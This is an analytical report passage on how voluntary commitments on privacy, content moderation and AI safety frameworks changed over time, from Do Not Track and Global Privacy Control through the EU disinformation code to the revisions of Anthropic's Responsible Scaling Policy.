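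Three months later, Microsoft said that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal unless users turned it off. The alliance objected that its members had agreed to honour Do Not Track only if it was not the default, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*. In October the alliance told members that they could ignore signals a browser had set automatically, and that nobody would penalise them for it. An industry lawyer told AdExchanger, in *Do-Not-Track On by Default?*, that this had been the position since February.

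The advertisers' objection had some merit, because the White House had referred to consumers choosing, and the final specification also requires ordinary browsers to leave the setting off until the user decides. But a company that receives "DNT: 1" can't tell from the header whether the user or Microsoft turned the setting on, so ignoring Internet Explorer's signals meant ignoring some deliberate choices. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015, but most advertising companies still did not honour the signal.

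The default also gave companies more to lose from keeping the promise. They lose little by offering an opt-out that hardly anyone uses, but a setting that covers everyone with a popular browser could remove a large part of the audience for targeted advertising. The alliance's later behaviour fits this explanation. As more people turned the signal on, the alliance proposed a narrower meaning for Do Not Track, according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013). Under the proposal, if someone with the setting on read six pages about hotels in Lisbon, an advertising company would face limits on keeping the addresses of those pages, but it could still record that the person was "interested in travel" and use that to choose advertisements.

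The W3C group rejected the proposal in July 2013, and the alliance left in September. In its resignation letter, the alliance complained that after two years the group had still not defined "tracking" or the harm it wanted to prevent. The group's departing co-chair, Peter Swire (2013), replied that the group had spent more time on the alliance's text than on anyone else's. He no longer saw a workable way to reach a standard that both advertisers and privacy advocates would support.

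The group eventually defined tracking, roughly as collecting data on a person's activity across unrelated sites and using or sharing it outside the setting where it was collected. By June 2018 all the major browsers could send the signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). But too few companies had adopted the standard, and Jia (2019) announced the group's end in January 2019. Apple removed the setting from Safari the next month. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) notes that the signal could help companies track people, since an unusual combination of browser settings makes a person easier to recognise.

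California had meanwhile passed a law, in force from 2014, that required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track. A site could comply by stating that it did not respond.

### A similar signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC) works in almost the same way as Do Not Track. The browser sends a header with the value 1 to tell a business that the user does not want it to sell or share their data. GPC's backers included Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the privacy-focused browser company Brave.

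Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining opt-out signal* that this time the legal right came before the signal. California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave residents the right to refuse the sale of their data, and from January 2021 the state required businesses to honour Global Privacy Control (GPC) as a way to use that right. Advertisers did not have to agree on what "tracking" meant, because the signal relied on terms in the law.

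The first well-known enforcement case came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million and change its practices. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that Sephora had let other companies collect data about its shoppers in return for advertising and analytics services. He considered this a sale, and Sephora's website had ignored GPC signals from shoppers who didn't want their data sold. The state had given the company 30 days to fix the problem before it took action. The sum was small for a large retailer, but the case showed other companies that swapping data for a service could count as selling it.

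Many people still couldn't send the signal without installing extra software. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required the setting in browsers and mobile operating systems. In October 2025 he signed the California Opt Me Out Act, which requires it only in browsers, starting on 1 January 2027. The setting must be easy for a reasonable person to find and use, according to Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). A browser maker that provides it is not liable if a website ignores the signal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill amending the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018*.

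According to The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025), the law may also help people elsewhere. A company that has to build the setting for Californians may find it simpler to offer it to everyone, much as carmakers did with cleaner cars. Other states have copied the legal duty. More than half of the 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws require or at least recommend that organisations respect such signals, according to Gilbert's *What to expect when you’re expecting the Global Privacy Control* (2026).

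Legal backing for the GPC signal has not made companies comply reliably. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a March 2026 audit of 7,634 websites found Google ignoring the signal in 86% of cases. The figure doesn't show how many of those cases were illegal, since the law restricts selling and sharing data, not all collection, but it suggests a large gap between policy and practice.

California is still tightening its rules. On 4 December 2026 the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy (2026), proposed requiring businesses to honour the signal before they use tracking technology to sell or share data. The proposal would also name GPC and expand reporting requirements. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

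### When breaking a promise counts as deception

American law forbids businesses to deceive consumers, and the FTC treats a false statement in a privacy policy like a false claim in an advertisement. The government can therefore hold a company to a promise about data even if no privacy law required the company to make it.

The FTC began using this power against websites in the late 1990s. It accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of misrepresenting why it collected people's details. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop that had promised never to share customers' information. Muris wanted to go further by planting names on customer lists to check whether companies passed the lists on.

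A first offence usually brings no fine. Instead, the company agrees to an order that typically lasts 20 years, and the FTC can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. The order can also require much more than the original promise.

In 2010, Google used information from people's Gmail accounts to launch a social network called Buzz. The FTC alleged that this broke Google's privacy promises, and in 2011 Google agreed to an FTC order that required it to set up a company-wide privacy programme and undergo outside assessments every two years for 20 years. In 2012, Google paid a $22.5 million penalty because, according to the FTC, it had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not place tracking cookies on their computers and then placed them anyway.

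The penalty was a record for breaking an FTC order, but it equalled only about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue. For voluntary schemes, the complaint was more important than the penalty. Google had publicly said that it belonged to the NAI, whose code required members to disclose how they collected data, and the FTC treated that statement as another misrepresentation. A company could therefore break the law by falsely claiming to follow a voluntary code.

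In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, including by giving apps access to information that users had limited to friends, if those friends used the apps. Facebook accepted an order that became final in 2012. It later emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users through an app. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, roughly a month's revenue, for violating the order. It also had to create a privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, arguing that it did too little to change the business model behind the violations.

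In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that these cases grew into a body of law. Hardly any went to court, but lawyers studied the settlements to learn what the FTC would tolerate, as they would study judges' decisions. In Solove and Hartzog's account, the FTC moved from enforcing the exact words of a policy to protecting what consumers could reasonably expect. If they are right, many narrow promises together created obligations even for companies that had made no such promises.

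One reply is that companies learned to promise less. If a policy says only that a company "may share information with partners to improve our services", it is very hard to show that the company broke it. Companies therefore have a reason to be vague, since even a careful company takes a greater legal risk by making a precise promise than a careless one does by making a vague promise.

Solove and Hartzog's account answers part of this objection. In 2009 the FTC acted against the retailer Sears, which had paid customers to install software that recorded nearly everything they did online. Sears had disclosed this only deep in a long licence agreement, which the FTC considered deceptive. Vague or buried wording therefore doesn't always protect a company, but it does make a case harder to bring. A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. LabMD, a medical testing company, fought an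 FTC data security order in court and won in 2018 because the judges found the order too vague to enforce. The settlements have clearly influenced other companies, but they are less secure than a statute.

### Google's promise to remove third-party cookies

In January 2020 Google said it planned to stop supporting *third-party cookies* in Chrome, the world's most popular browser, within two years. These cookies come from a site other than the one a person is visiting, and advertisers use them to follow people across the web. Safari and Firefox were already blocking many of them. Google wanted to replace them with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox, some of which would let advertisers target groups of people without identifying individuals.

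Under an escape clause in the announcement, Google would remove the cookies only once the new tools met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers, and Google would decide when they did.

| Date | What Google announced |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Removal postponed to late 2023 |
| July 2022 | Removal postponed to the second half of 2024 |
| January 2024 | Cookies blocked for 1% of Chrome users as a test |
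| April 2024 | Removal postponed to early 2025 |
| July 2024 | Cookies to stay, with a new way for users to choose |
| April 2025 | No new prompt for users, who keep the existing settings |
| October 2025 | Most Privacy Sandbox tools to end |

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) made the promise harder to keep. It opened an investigation in January 2021 because it feared that removing the cookies would hurt competing advertising companies, while Google could still use the data it collected through its own services. In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google not to remove the cookies until the CMA's competition concerns had been resolved, and not to design the new tools to favour Google's own advertising business.

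The only binding part of the plan therefore protected Google's competitors, and nothing obliged Google to protect users' privacy. The CMA released Google from the commitments in October 2025 because Google no longer planned to remove the cookies.

The CMA was one of several obstacles to Google blocking third-party cookies. Google ran a large business placing advertisements on other companies' websites, which gave it a commercial reason to delay and a competition problem. Apple and Mozilla had no such business, so they could block the cookies in Safari and Firefox much more easily. Publishers and advertisers also complained that Google's new tools were not good enough. Outsiders can't tell which of these obstacles mattered most, and Google might have kept the cookies even without the CMA.

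Deception law was not much help either. The FTC can compare a privacy policy with a company's current practices, but Google had announced a conditional plan. Showing that the announcement was deceptive would probably have required proof that Google never intended to carry it out, and four years of work on the replacement tools suggest that it did intend to.

### What separated the promises that hardened

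| Promise | Scope | Strictness | Bindingness | Coverage | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAI opt-out | Wider after 2008 | Little clear change | Voluntary, but false claims of compliance are illegal | Fell from 12 members to two, then grew | Opt-outs often failed |
| Do Not Track | Disputed throughout | No duty to comply | None for most recipients | All major browsers, few advertisers | Mostly ignored |
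| GPC | Sale and sharing of data | Rising | Law in California and other states | Growing by state | Large gaps |
| Google and Facebook privacy policies | From specific claims to company-wide programmes | Higher | 20-year orders | Direct effect on two firms | Both paid penalties for alleged violations |
| Chrome cookie removal | 1% of users at most | Deadline slipped, then disappeared | None for privacy | Google alone | Cookies remain |

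Do Not Track and GPC are the most useful pair to compare because their technology is so similar. Browser makers widely adopted Do Not Track, but advertisers ignored it. GPC started with much less browser support but had legal backing. The comparison is imperfect because the GPC request is also narrower, and a law that tried to enforce the broadest meaning of Do Not Track would have met far more resistance.

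Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a case of a commitment growing, but the growth began outside the companies that GPC binds. Do Not Track had produced a workable technique, and some of the same organisations reused it once there was a legal right to opt out. The theory that commitments grow when people can reuse what they have already built therefore fits campaigners and browser makers better than advertisers, who had built very little.

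Deception law was another way to make promises binding. It worked when a company had made a specific public claim about its current behaviour and an investigator could show that the claim was false. The White House had hoped to use the same power for Do Not Track, but most advertising companies never individually promised to honour the signal, so the FTC had little to enforce. Twitter did promise to in 2012, but it ended its support in 2017. A company can escape deception law by changing its policy before it changes its practice, but changing a policy doesn't remove a California business's legal duty to honour GPC.

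Campaigners who want a promise to become binding should therefore ask the company to state precisely what it does today and to give outsiders a way to check. The condition attached to Google's cookie plan mattered more than its date. Legal duties also seem to need inspectors, judging by the 86% figure for Google.

### Did the voluntary schemes delay a federal law?

The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, argues that the industry's claims about self-regulation were the "principal reason" Congress did not pass a privacy law. Dixon thinks the NAI succeeded only in lulling regulators. The timing offers some support for these views. The NAI published its principles while the FTC was asking for legislation, and the industry made its Do Not Track promise on the day the White House announced plans for a privacy law. In both cases, opponents of a law could cite the promise, as the theory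 of pre-emption predicts.

But the FTC asked for a law in 2000 even while praising the NAI, and Muris gave other reasons for dropping the request. If the voluntary schemes had been the main obstacle to a law, their failures should have revived the push for one. The NAI was down to two members by 2002 and the Do Not Track talks collapsed in 2013, yet Congress did not pass a general privacy law after either. Supporters of pre-emption theory could answer that it was too late by then, because a campaign is hard to rebuild. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test.

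The schemes probably helped delay a federal law, perhaps by a few years after 2000, without being the main reason that none passed. Members of Congress also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. In 2022 a House committee approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it, partly because Californians objected that it would weaken their state's protections.

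Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, collected enough signatures to put a strict privacy measure on California's 2018 ballot. To get him to withdraw it, legislators passed the Consumer Privacy Act in about a week. The companies could not pre-empt him with another voluntary opt-out because he had already paid for the campaign.

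## Content moderation: from shared databases and voluntary codes to European law

Advertising companies stood to lose a lot of revenue if people could easily opt out of tracking. Social media companies had far less to lose by removing images of child abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere and repel advertisers. They later used the tool they had adopted for those images on terrorist propaganda too. European governments pressed the companies for promises about hate speech and disinformation, and eventually passed laws on the same subjects.

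### How a shared database recognises an image

People who trade abuse images pass the same pictures around for years. A computer can easily spot an exact copy of a known picture, but resizing the picture or adding a small mark defeats that check. To solve this problem, Microsoft (2009) released PhotoDNA, a tool it developed with Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College. PhotoDNA reduces a picture to a *hash*, a string of numbers that identifies it. Similar pictures get similar hashes, so a slightly altered copy still matches.

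Facebook later developed PDQ, a method that works on the same principle. GIFCT (2021), an industry body that runs a database of terrorist material, describes the steps. The software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to a standard size. It then converts the pattern of light and dark into a hash of 256 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ.

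Suppose a company treats 30 or fewer differences as a match. A copy of a banned picture with a logo in one corner might differ from the original in 12 positions, so the software would flag it. An unrelated photograph would differ in about 128 positions, half the total, and would pass. If the company raised its limit, it would catch more heavily edited copies but also flag more innocent pictures.

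When one company finds a banned picture, it adds the picture's hash to the shared database. Other companies check new uploads against the database, so they can recognise the picture without having received a copy. Nobody can rebuild the picture from its hash. In GIFCT's database, a match doesn't delete anything automatically, and each company decides what to do under its own rules.

### From child abuse to terrorist propaganda

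In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced that they would share hashes of terrorist images and videos. They were responding to pressure from governments around the world, according to Space Daily's *Major tech firms team up to curb 'terrorist content'* (2016). The European Commission had just criticised the companies for doing too little about hate speech (ITPro, *Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter unite to fight terrorist propaganda*). In June 2017, the four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, or GIFCT (Microsoft, 2017).

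Governments broadly agree on what counts as an image of child abuse, but they have no common definition of terrorism. The companies therefore started with material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which in practice meant mostly al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Islamic State.

They have widened the scope several times since. In March 2019 a white supremacist livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GIFCT let members share hashes of his video, and later of other attackers' videos of their violence. But members still couldn't share hashes of his manifesto, which the attacker at a Walmart in El Paso named as an inspiration a few months later. In July 2021 GIFCT decided to add manifestos. It also planned to use lists from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance to add material from groups such as the Proud Boys, Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters. By December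 2022 the written rules also covered branded terrorist publications and some web links, according to GIFCT (2022).

Membership has grown too, from four companies in 2017 to 39 at the end of 2025. The database held about 408,000 distinct items by then, up from 320,000 in July 2021, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Companies that want to join must publish rules against terrorism, issue regular transparency reports and commit publicly to human rights. GIFCT could offer use of the shared database in return for these promises, which had little to do with hashes. In 2025, six companies made the human rights commitment and three issued their first transparency report while working with GIFCT's membership staff.

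Most of this growth resembles a ratchet, except that any member can leave. X (formerly Twitter), a founder, left in 2025 to focus on its own safety work. Anthropic, TikTok and five others joined that year.

### Progress or censorship creep?

The legal scholar Danielle Citron had already warned that this kind of growth could do harm. In *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (2018), she argued that European officials were using the threat of new laws to get companies to change their rules on speech. Companies apply those rules worldwide, so pressure from one government can get posts removed in countries where they are legal. Terms such as "extremist" are also vague enough to be applied to journalists and political opponents. A shared database makes this worse, because one company's mistake can spread to all the others.

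Evelyn Douek, another legal scholar, made a related criticism in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). She objects that a few large companies can decide in private what the rest of the industry will treat as terrorism, and that outsiders cannot check or appeal the decision. A small company with few moderators may accept whatever the database flags. Douek does not object to all cooperation between platforms.

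GIFCT's own figures partly support the critics. At the end of 2025, about 92% of the hashes had a label describing the behaviour involved. Three quarters of those labels were for glorifying terrorist acts, and only 2% were for imminent, credible threats. Context is especially important for glorification, since a news report and a propaganda video can contain the same footage. Members can record whether they agree with a hash's label, but only about 2% of hashes had any feedback. Nearly all of it was positive, though members may not have examined the other 98% closely.

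However, glorification already made up 77% of the database in July 2021, before the largest expansion of the rules. The database has grown without shifting towards vaguer material, so contestable material was in it almost from the start.

The narrow starting point was unfair in its own way, because keeping the original list would have spared far-right groups the scrutiny that others already faced. A human rights assessment that GIFCT commissioned found a widespread view that the database reflected a bias in counterterrorism, with too much attention to Islamist material and too little to white supremacists. Some of the pressure to widen the rules therefore came from people concerned about rights.

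Fear that a first commitment will grow can also stop it altogether. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs with hashes of known child abuse images before uploading them to its storage service. Security researchers and civil liberties groups had little objection to this use, but they warned that governments would soon demand that Apple search for other material, and they did not believe that Apple could refuse. Apple postponed the plan within weeks and dropped it in 2022.

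Whether GIFCT's expansion has done more good than harm depends mainly on how often members remove legitimate posts because of a match. Outsiders can't measure this, because only GIFCT and its members, who run the system, can use the database. This is partly why the evidence of harm is much thinner than the evidence of the expansion. Researchers at the University of Maryland have recommended ways to make the database more accurate and open, which GIFCT planned to adopt during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

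### Europe's hate speech code

On 31 May 2016, the same four companies separately promised the European Commission that they would review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove the posts if necessary. Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, LinkedIn and others signed later (Pingen, 2021, *Commission*).

The Commission checked on the companies through organisations across the EU, which spent several weeks reporting posts they considered illegal and recording what the companies did.

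| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The early improvement is impressive for a code with no penalties, but the later decline is harder to explain. Twitter's removal rate fell to 45% in the last round, but the organisations did that round's testing in spring 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. TikTok's removal rate fell from 80% to 60% in a year, while YouTube's rose from 59% to 90%, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2021) and its factsheet for the following round. Such large swings suggest that the results depended on the mix of reported posts as well as on the companies' effort.

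A higher removal rate is not always better. The organisations reported posts they believed were illegal, but a company could reasonably disagree, and one that removed every reported post would score 100% even if some were lawful. The 24-hour figure is a fairer test because it measures whether the company reviewed the report in time, not what it decided. In its press release on the last round, *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022), the European Commission regretted that this figure had fallen for two rounds in a row. But at 64% it was still a majority, so the companies as a group were keeping the literal promise they made in 2016.

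In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised code under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The signatories, including X, promised to review at least two thirds of the reports from approved monitoring organisations within 24 hours. On paper the commitment became more binding and stricter, rising from a majority of reports to two thirds. But the new minimum was only slightly above the companies' worst recent result and far below the 90% they had achieved in 2020.

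### Why Germany didn't wait

Germany had already obtained a similar promise in December 2015, when Facebook, Google and Twitter told the government that they would review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. The government then asked jugendschutz.net, an organisation that protects young people online, to test the companies. In results published in March 2017, Google's YouTube had deleted 90% of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%.

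Germany's justice minister, Heiko Maas, concluded that voluntary measures had failed. In June 2017 parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG. It required platforms with more than two million users in Germany to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. Companies that systematically failed to do so risked fines of up to €50 million.

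The theory of pre-emption predicts nearly the opposite. The companies' voluntary promise covered most of their industry, but it helped to produce a law because it was specific enough for the government to show that two of the three had not done enough. The law also applied to YouTube, despite its 90%. A company that keeps a joint promise may still be regulated if its rivals break theirs, which gives it less reason to make the effort.

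Critics of NetzDG thought platforms would delete lawful posts to be safe, since the fines applied only to illegal posts that stayed up. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of the posts that people reported under the law and Twitter about 11%, so both left most reported posts up. These figures don't show how many of the deleted posts were lawful.

NetzDG may have done more damage abroad. Mchangama and Fiss argued in *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2019) that at least 13 countries, including Russia, had adopted or proposed similar laws, some with far broader definitions of illegal content. The German example made it easier for governments that wanted to censor their critics to present their laws as respectable, though they could have found another model. The DSA replaced most of NetzDG in 2024.

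### A stronger disinformation code

Disinformation is harder to regulate than hate speech because most false statements are legal. The EU's first disinformation code, from 2018, was voluntary, and its commitments were rather general. The Commission asked for a stronger code, and in 2022 the signatories agreed on a new version with 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. Their subjects included political advertising, cooperation with fact-checkers and data for researchers. Each company chose which measures to sign up to for each of its services.

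The new version was longer and more precise, and it provided for regular reports in a standard format. The first reports, in early 2023, were poor. According to The Journal, a team of nine academics found that 55% of the written answers and 64% of the figures due under the code were missing or incomplete. Mündges and Park (2024) later published the systematic review, *But did they really?* Because the code set out exactly what companies should report, outsiders could at least show what was missing.

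Twitter (now X) left the code in May 2023, seven months after Musk took over. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied in a tweet: "You can run but you can't hide." He was referring to the DSA, which would apply to the largest platforms from that August whether or not they belonged to any code.

The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create, such as threats to elections, and to take reasonable steps against them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The law also allows for codes of conduct that describe what those steps might be. On 13 February 2025 the Commission and national regulators accepted the disinformation code as one of these codes, effective 1 July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest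 reports*.

The code remains voluntary, but a signature now has legal consequences. Independent auditors check every year whether a large platform has kept the commitments it signed. A platform that refuses a commitment must show that it handles the risk at least as well in another way. American deception law can punish a company for a false promise but doesn't require a company that makes no promise to explain why.

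### Fewer promises as the law approached

The companies revised which measures they had signed up to just before the code gained its new status. *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, by the campaign group Democracy Reporting International, counts the measures each service had signed in 2022 and in January 2025. Its figures, added up by company, give the following totals.

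| Company | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (3 services) | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google (3 services) | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta (4 services) | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Total | 845 | 581 | −31% |

The cuts were deepest where the code asked companies to work with outsiders or to change how their services operate. Measures to support fact-checkers fell by 64%, and measures to help researchers by 52%. Measures on running the code, such as attending its permanent task force, hardly changed. Every company withdrew from a commitment to help fund an independent body to vet researchers seeking access to data.

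TikTok added a condition that it would keep some of its fact-checking commitments only if similar platforms kept theirs, so a withdrawal by Meta could release TikTok as well.

The count can't show why the companies withdrew. Google and TikTok said that the measures on political advertising no longer applied because they did not allow political advertisements. That explains only part of the fall. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) used slightly different totals in its earlier slides, with 855 measures in 2022 and 586 in 2025, and the number still fell by 28% when political advertising was left out. Bans on political advertising also need checking. A Romanian group found 437 advertisements with political content on Facebook pages in Romania despite Meta's ban in the EU, and only 21 of them had the right label, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update*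 (2026).

Other explanations were weaker. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, withdrew from all the fact-checking measures, saying they were out of proportion to its risks. Yet in its own risk assessment, LinkedIn rated false information about elections as a "high" risk and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its safeguards.

American politics may also have encouraged the cuts. The Commission published the new choices on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump, who opposed European regulation of American platforms, returned to the presidency. But politics does not seem to explain everything, because the companies signed the revised hate speech code, which came under the DSA in the same week. They probably accepted that code because the hate speech it covered was already illegal, so they had to deal with it anyway. The disinformation commitments went well beyond their other duties,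 since most disinformation is legal.

WhatsApp and Messenger offer another rough comparison because, according to Democracy Reporting International, both were in principle outside the DSA's scope, so their commitments gained less legal force. Together they dropped 9% of their measures, while Facebook and Instagram, which have the same owner, dropped 15%. You would expect this gap if companies cut commitments because auditors were about to check them, but it amounts to only a few measures, so it is weak evidence on its own.

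Some of the withdrawn commitments had never had much effect. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, whose members had an interest in keeping the platforms' support, reviewed the reports for late 2024. In *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), it complained that platforms were formally abandoning commitments they had ignored for years while still presenting themselves as signatories. If so, the companies brought policy closer to practice by dropping commitments. That made the text more accurate, but fact-checkers lost a promise they could have quoted in later meetings.

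The commitments that survived have not given fact-checkers much influence. *Accountability in name only* (2026), a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, found that they still had only a marginal role and knew little about how platforms used their work.

### Meta replaces its fact-checkers

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Under the programme, Meta had paid news organisations and specialist groups to check popular posts, and had shown posts they rated false to fewer people. Zuckerberg presented the change as a return to free expression. Many American conservatives had long accused the fact-checkers of political bias, so they saw ending the programme as correcting a harm.

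The replacement, Community Notes, follows a system that X uses. Volunteers write short corrections, and software publishes those that people with differing views rate as helpful. A note has no effect on how many people see the post or how much its author earns, according to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*.

By September 2026 the American version had more than 1.4 million contributors, who had written over 50,000 notes. A year earlier, 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, and Meta had published about 6% of them, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). The article reports that Meta had begun testing the system in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending fact-checking there too. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, had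 warned in March that notes were not an adequate replacement outside the United States, especially in polarised countries and during tense elections.

In the same month that it gave up its American programme, Meta kept nearly all its fact-checking commitments in the EU but warned that it would review them. It also kept paying fact-checkers in Latin America, where no comparable law applied, and gave no date for stopping. The DSA may therefore have made Meta more cautious in Europe, but it can't be the only reason the company retreated slowly.

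### What the law has enforced so far

The Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million, on X on 5 December 2025. It objected to the misleading design of X's paid blue check marks, an inadequate public library of advertisements and obstacles for researchers seeking data. The disinformation code that X had left also covered advertising and access for researchers, so leaving it had not freed X from duties on those subjects.

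Musk challenged the fine, and the American government announced that it would join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. X nevertheless drew up a plan for complying with the law, which the Commission approved in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

The Commission has since focused more on how platforms work than on what people post. In July 2026 it accused TikTok of failing to protect minors, and in November it told the company to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). It has also preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use.

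The most recent case, from 3 December 2026, concerns scams. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) alleges that millions of deceptive advertisements on Facebook and Instagram generated billions of views in the EU. Meta had identified the risk in its annual assessments, but it remained largely unchanged through the first four. If the Commission is right, Meta produced the reports the law required while the problem they described continued. Meta can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

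None of these cases resulted in a fine for breaking a commitment in either code. The DSA has made the codes more binding in principle, but outsiders can't yet tell how much a broken commitment will cost a company.

### Did the threat of a law make the codes grow?

The timing suggests that political pressure in Europe prompted these commitments. The companies signed the hate speech code and built the terrorism database while European governments were threatening to regulate them, and they strengthened the disinformation code after the European Commission asked them to. It is hard to think of a commercial reason for all three to happen when they did.

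The voluntary schemes did not spare the companies from legislation, if that was their aim. Germany passed NetzDG, and the EU adopted the DSA and a 2021 regulation that requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. The schemes may still have delayed or softened these laws, and they gave officials practice in measuring what platforms did.

The pre-emption model could also explain why the companies' results on hate speech fell in the two rounds after the Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020. Once the companies expected a law whatever they did, they had less reason to spend money on the code. The pandemic, which disrupted human moderation, could also account for some of the fall.

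The 2022 disinformation code fits this explanation less well. EU negotiators had already agreed on the DSA when the companies signed the longer version that June, and according to its preamble, the code was meant to become a code of conduct under the law. The companies took on more when a law was certain, then withdrew from nearly a third of the measures two and a half years later. In 2022 the audits were still distant, so signing carried little risk. By January 2025 they were close, and a company could fail an audit on any measure it kept. Critics can therefore best judge how much a company means by a promise from what it still signs in the last months before independent audits begin.

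## AI companies' safety frameworks from 2023 to 2026

AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them whenever they like, unlike the companies that signed Europe's disinformation code, which chose their commitments from a shared list. But Anthropic keeps old versions of its framework online with a log of changes, so outsiders can compare them clause by clause.

### If-then commitments and safety levels

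Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when large language models were essentially chat programs. The company wanted to prepare for dangers that did not exist yet, so it made *if-then commitments*. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place, or pause if they weren't ready.

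Anthropic grouped the safeguards into *AI Safety Levels*, or ASLs. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It called for filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and for better protection against theft of the model's weights. The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. It had therefore promised to meet standards it had not yet written, much as food companies promised to buy whatever chicken breeds a certifier later approved.

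Anthropic hoped that the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also hoped that other companies would copy the policy, in what Amodei calls a "race to the top". When a model crossed a threshold, the company planned to show governments and rivals the evidence and persuade them to act too. Persuading them mattered most for the higher levels, because Anthropic doubted that it could protect its models against a determined state on its own.

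### How the policy changed

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the pause commitment but made the rules around it more flexible. Anthropic now had to test its models thoroughly every six months instead of every three. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help now triggered further tests instead of automatically triggering ASL-3. The company also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

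Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had not fully complied with version 1. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Reporting a three-day delay shows that the company took the wording of its policy seriously. But part of its remedy was to double the interval between tests, so the same timing would have complied with the new version.

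On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed a footnote to narrow the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. After the change, it did not require protection against any sophisticated insider or anyone a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, although it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required it.

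Anthropic said it made the change because a weapon-maker is more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal it, and few employees could steal it anyway. This reasoning is sensible for chemical and biological weapons, but the company still met a security standard that it had just relaxed.

Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards moved to the second group, which Anthropic recommends but doesn't promise to adopt alone.

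| | Earlier position | Position after version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a framework | One in September 2023 | At least 12 | Widened |
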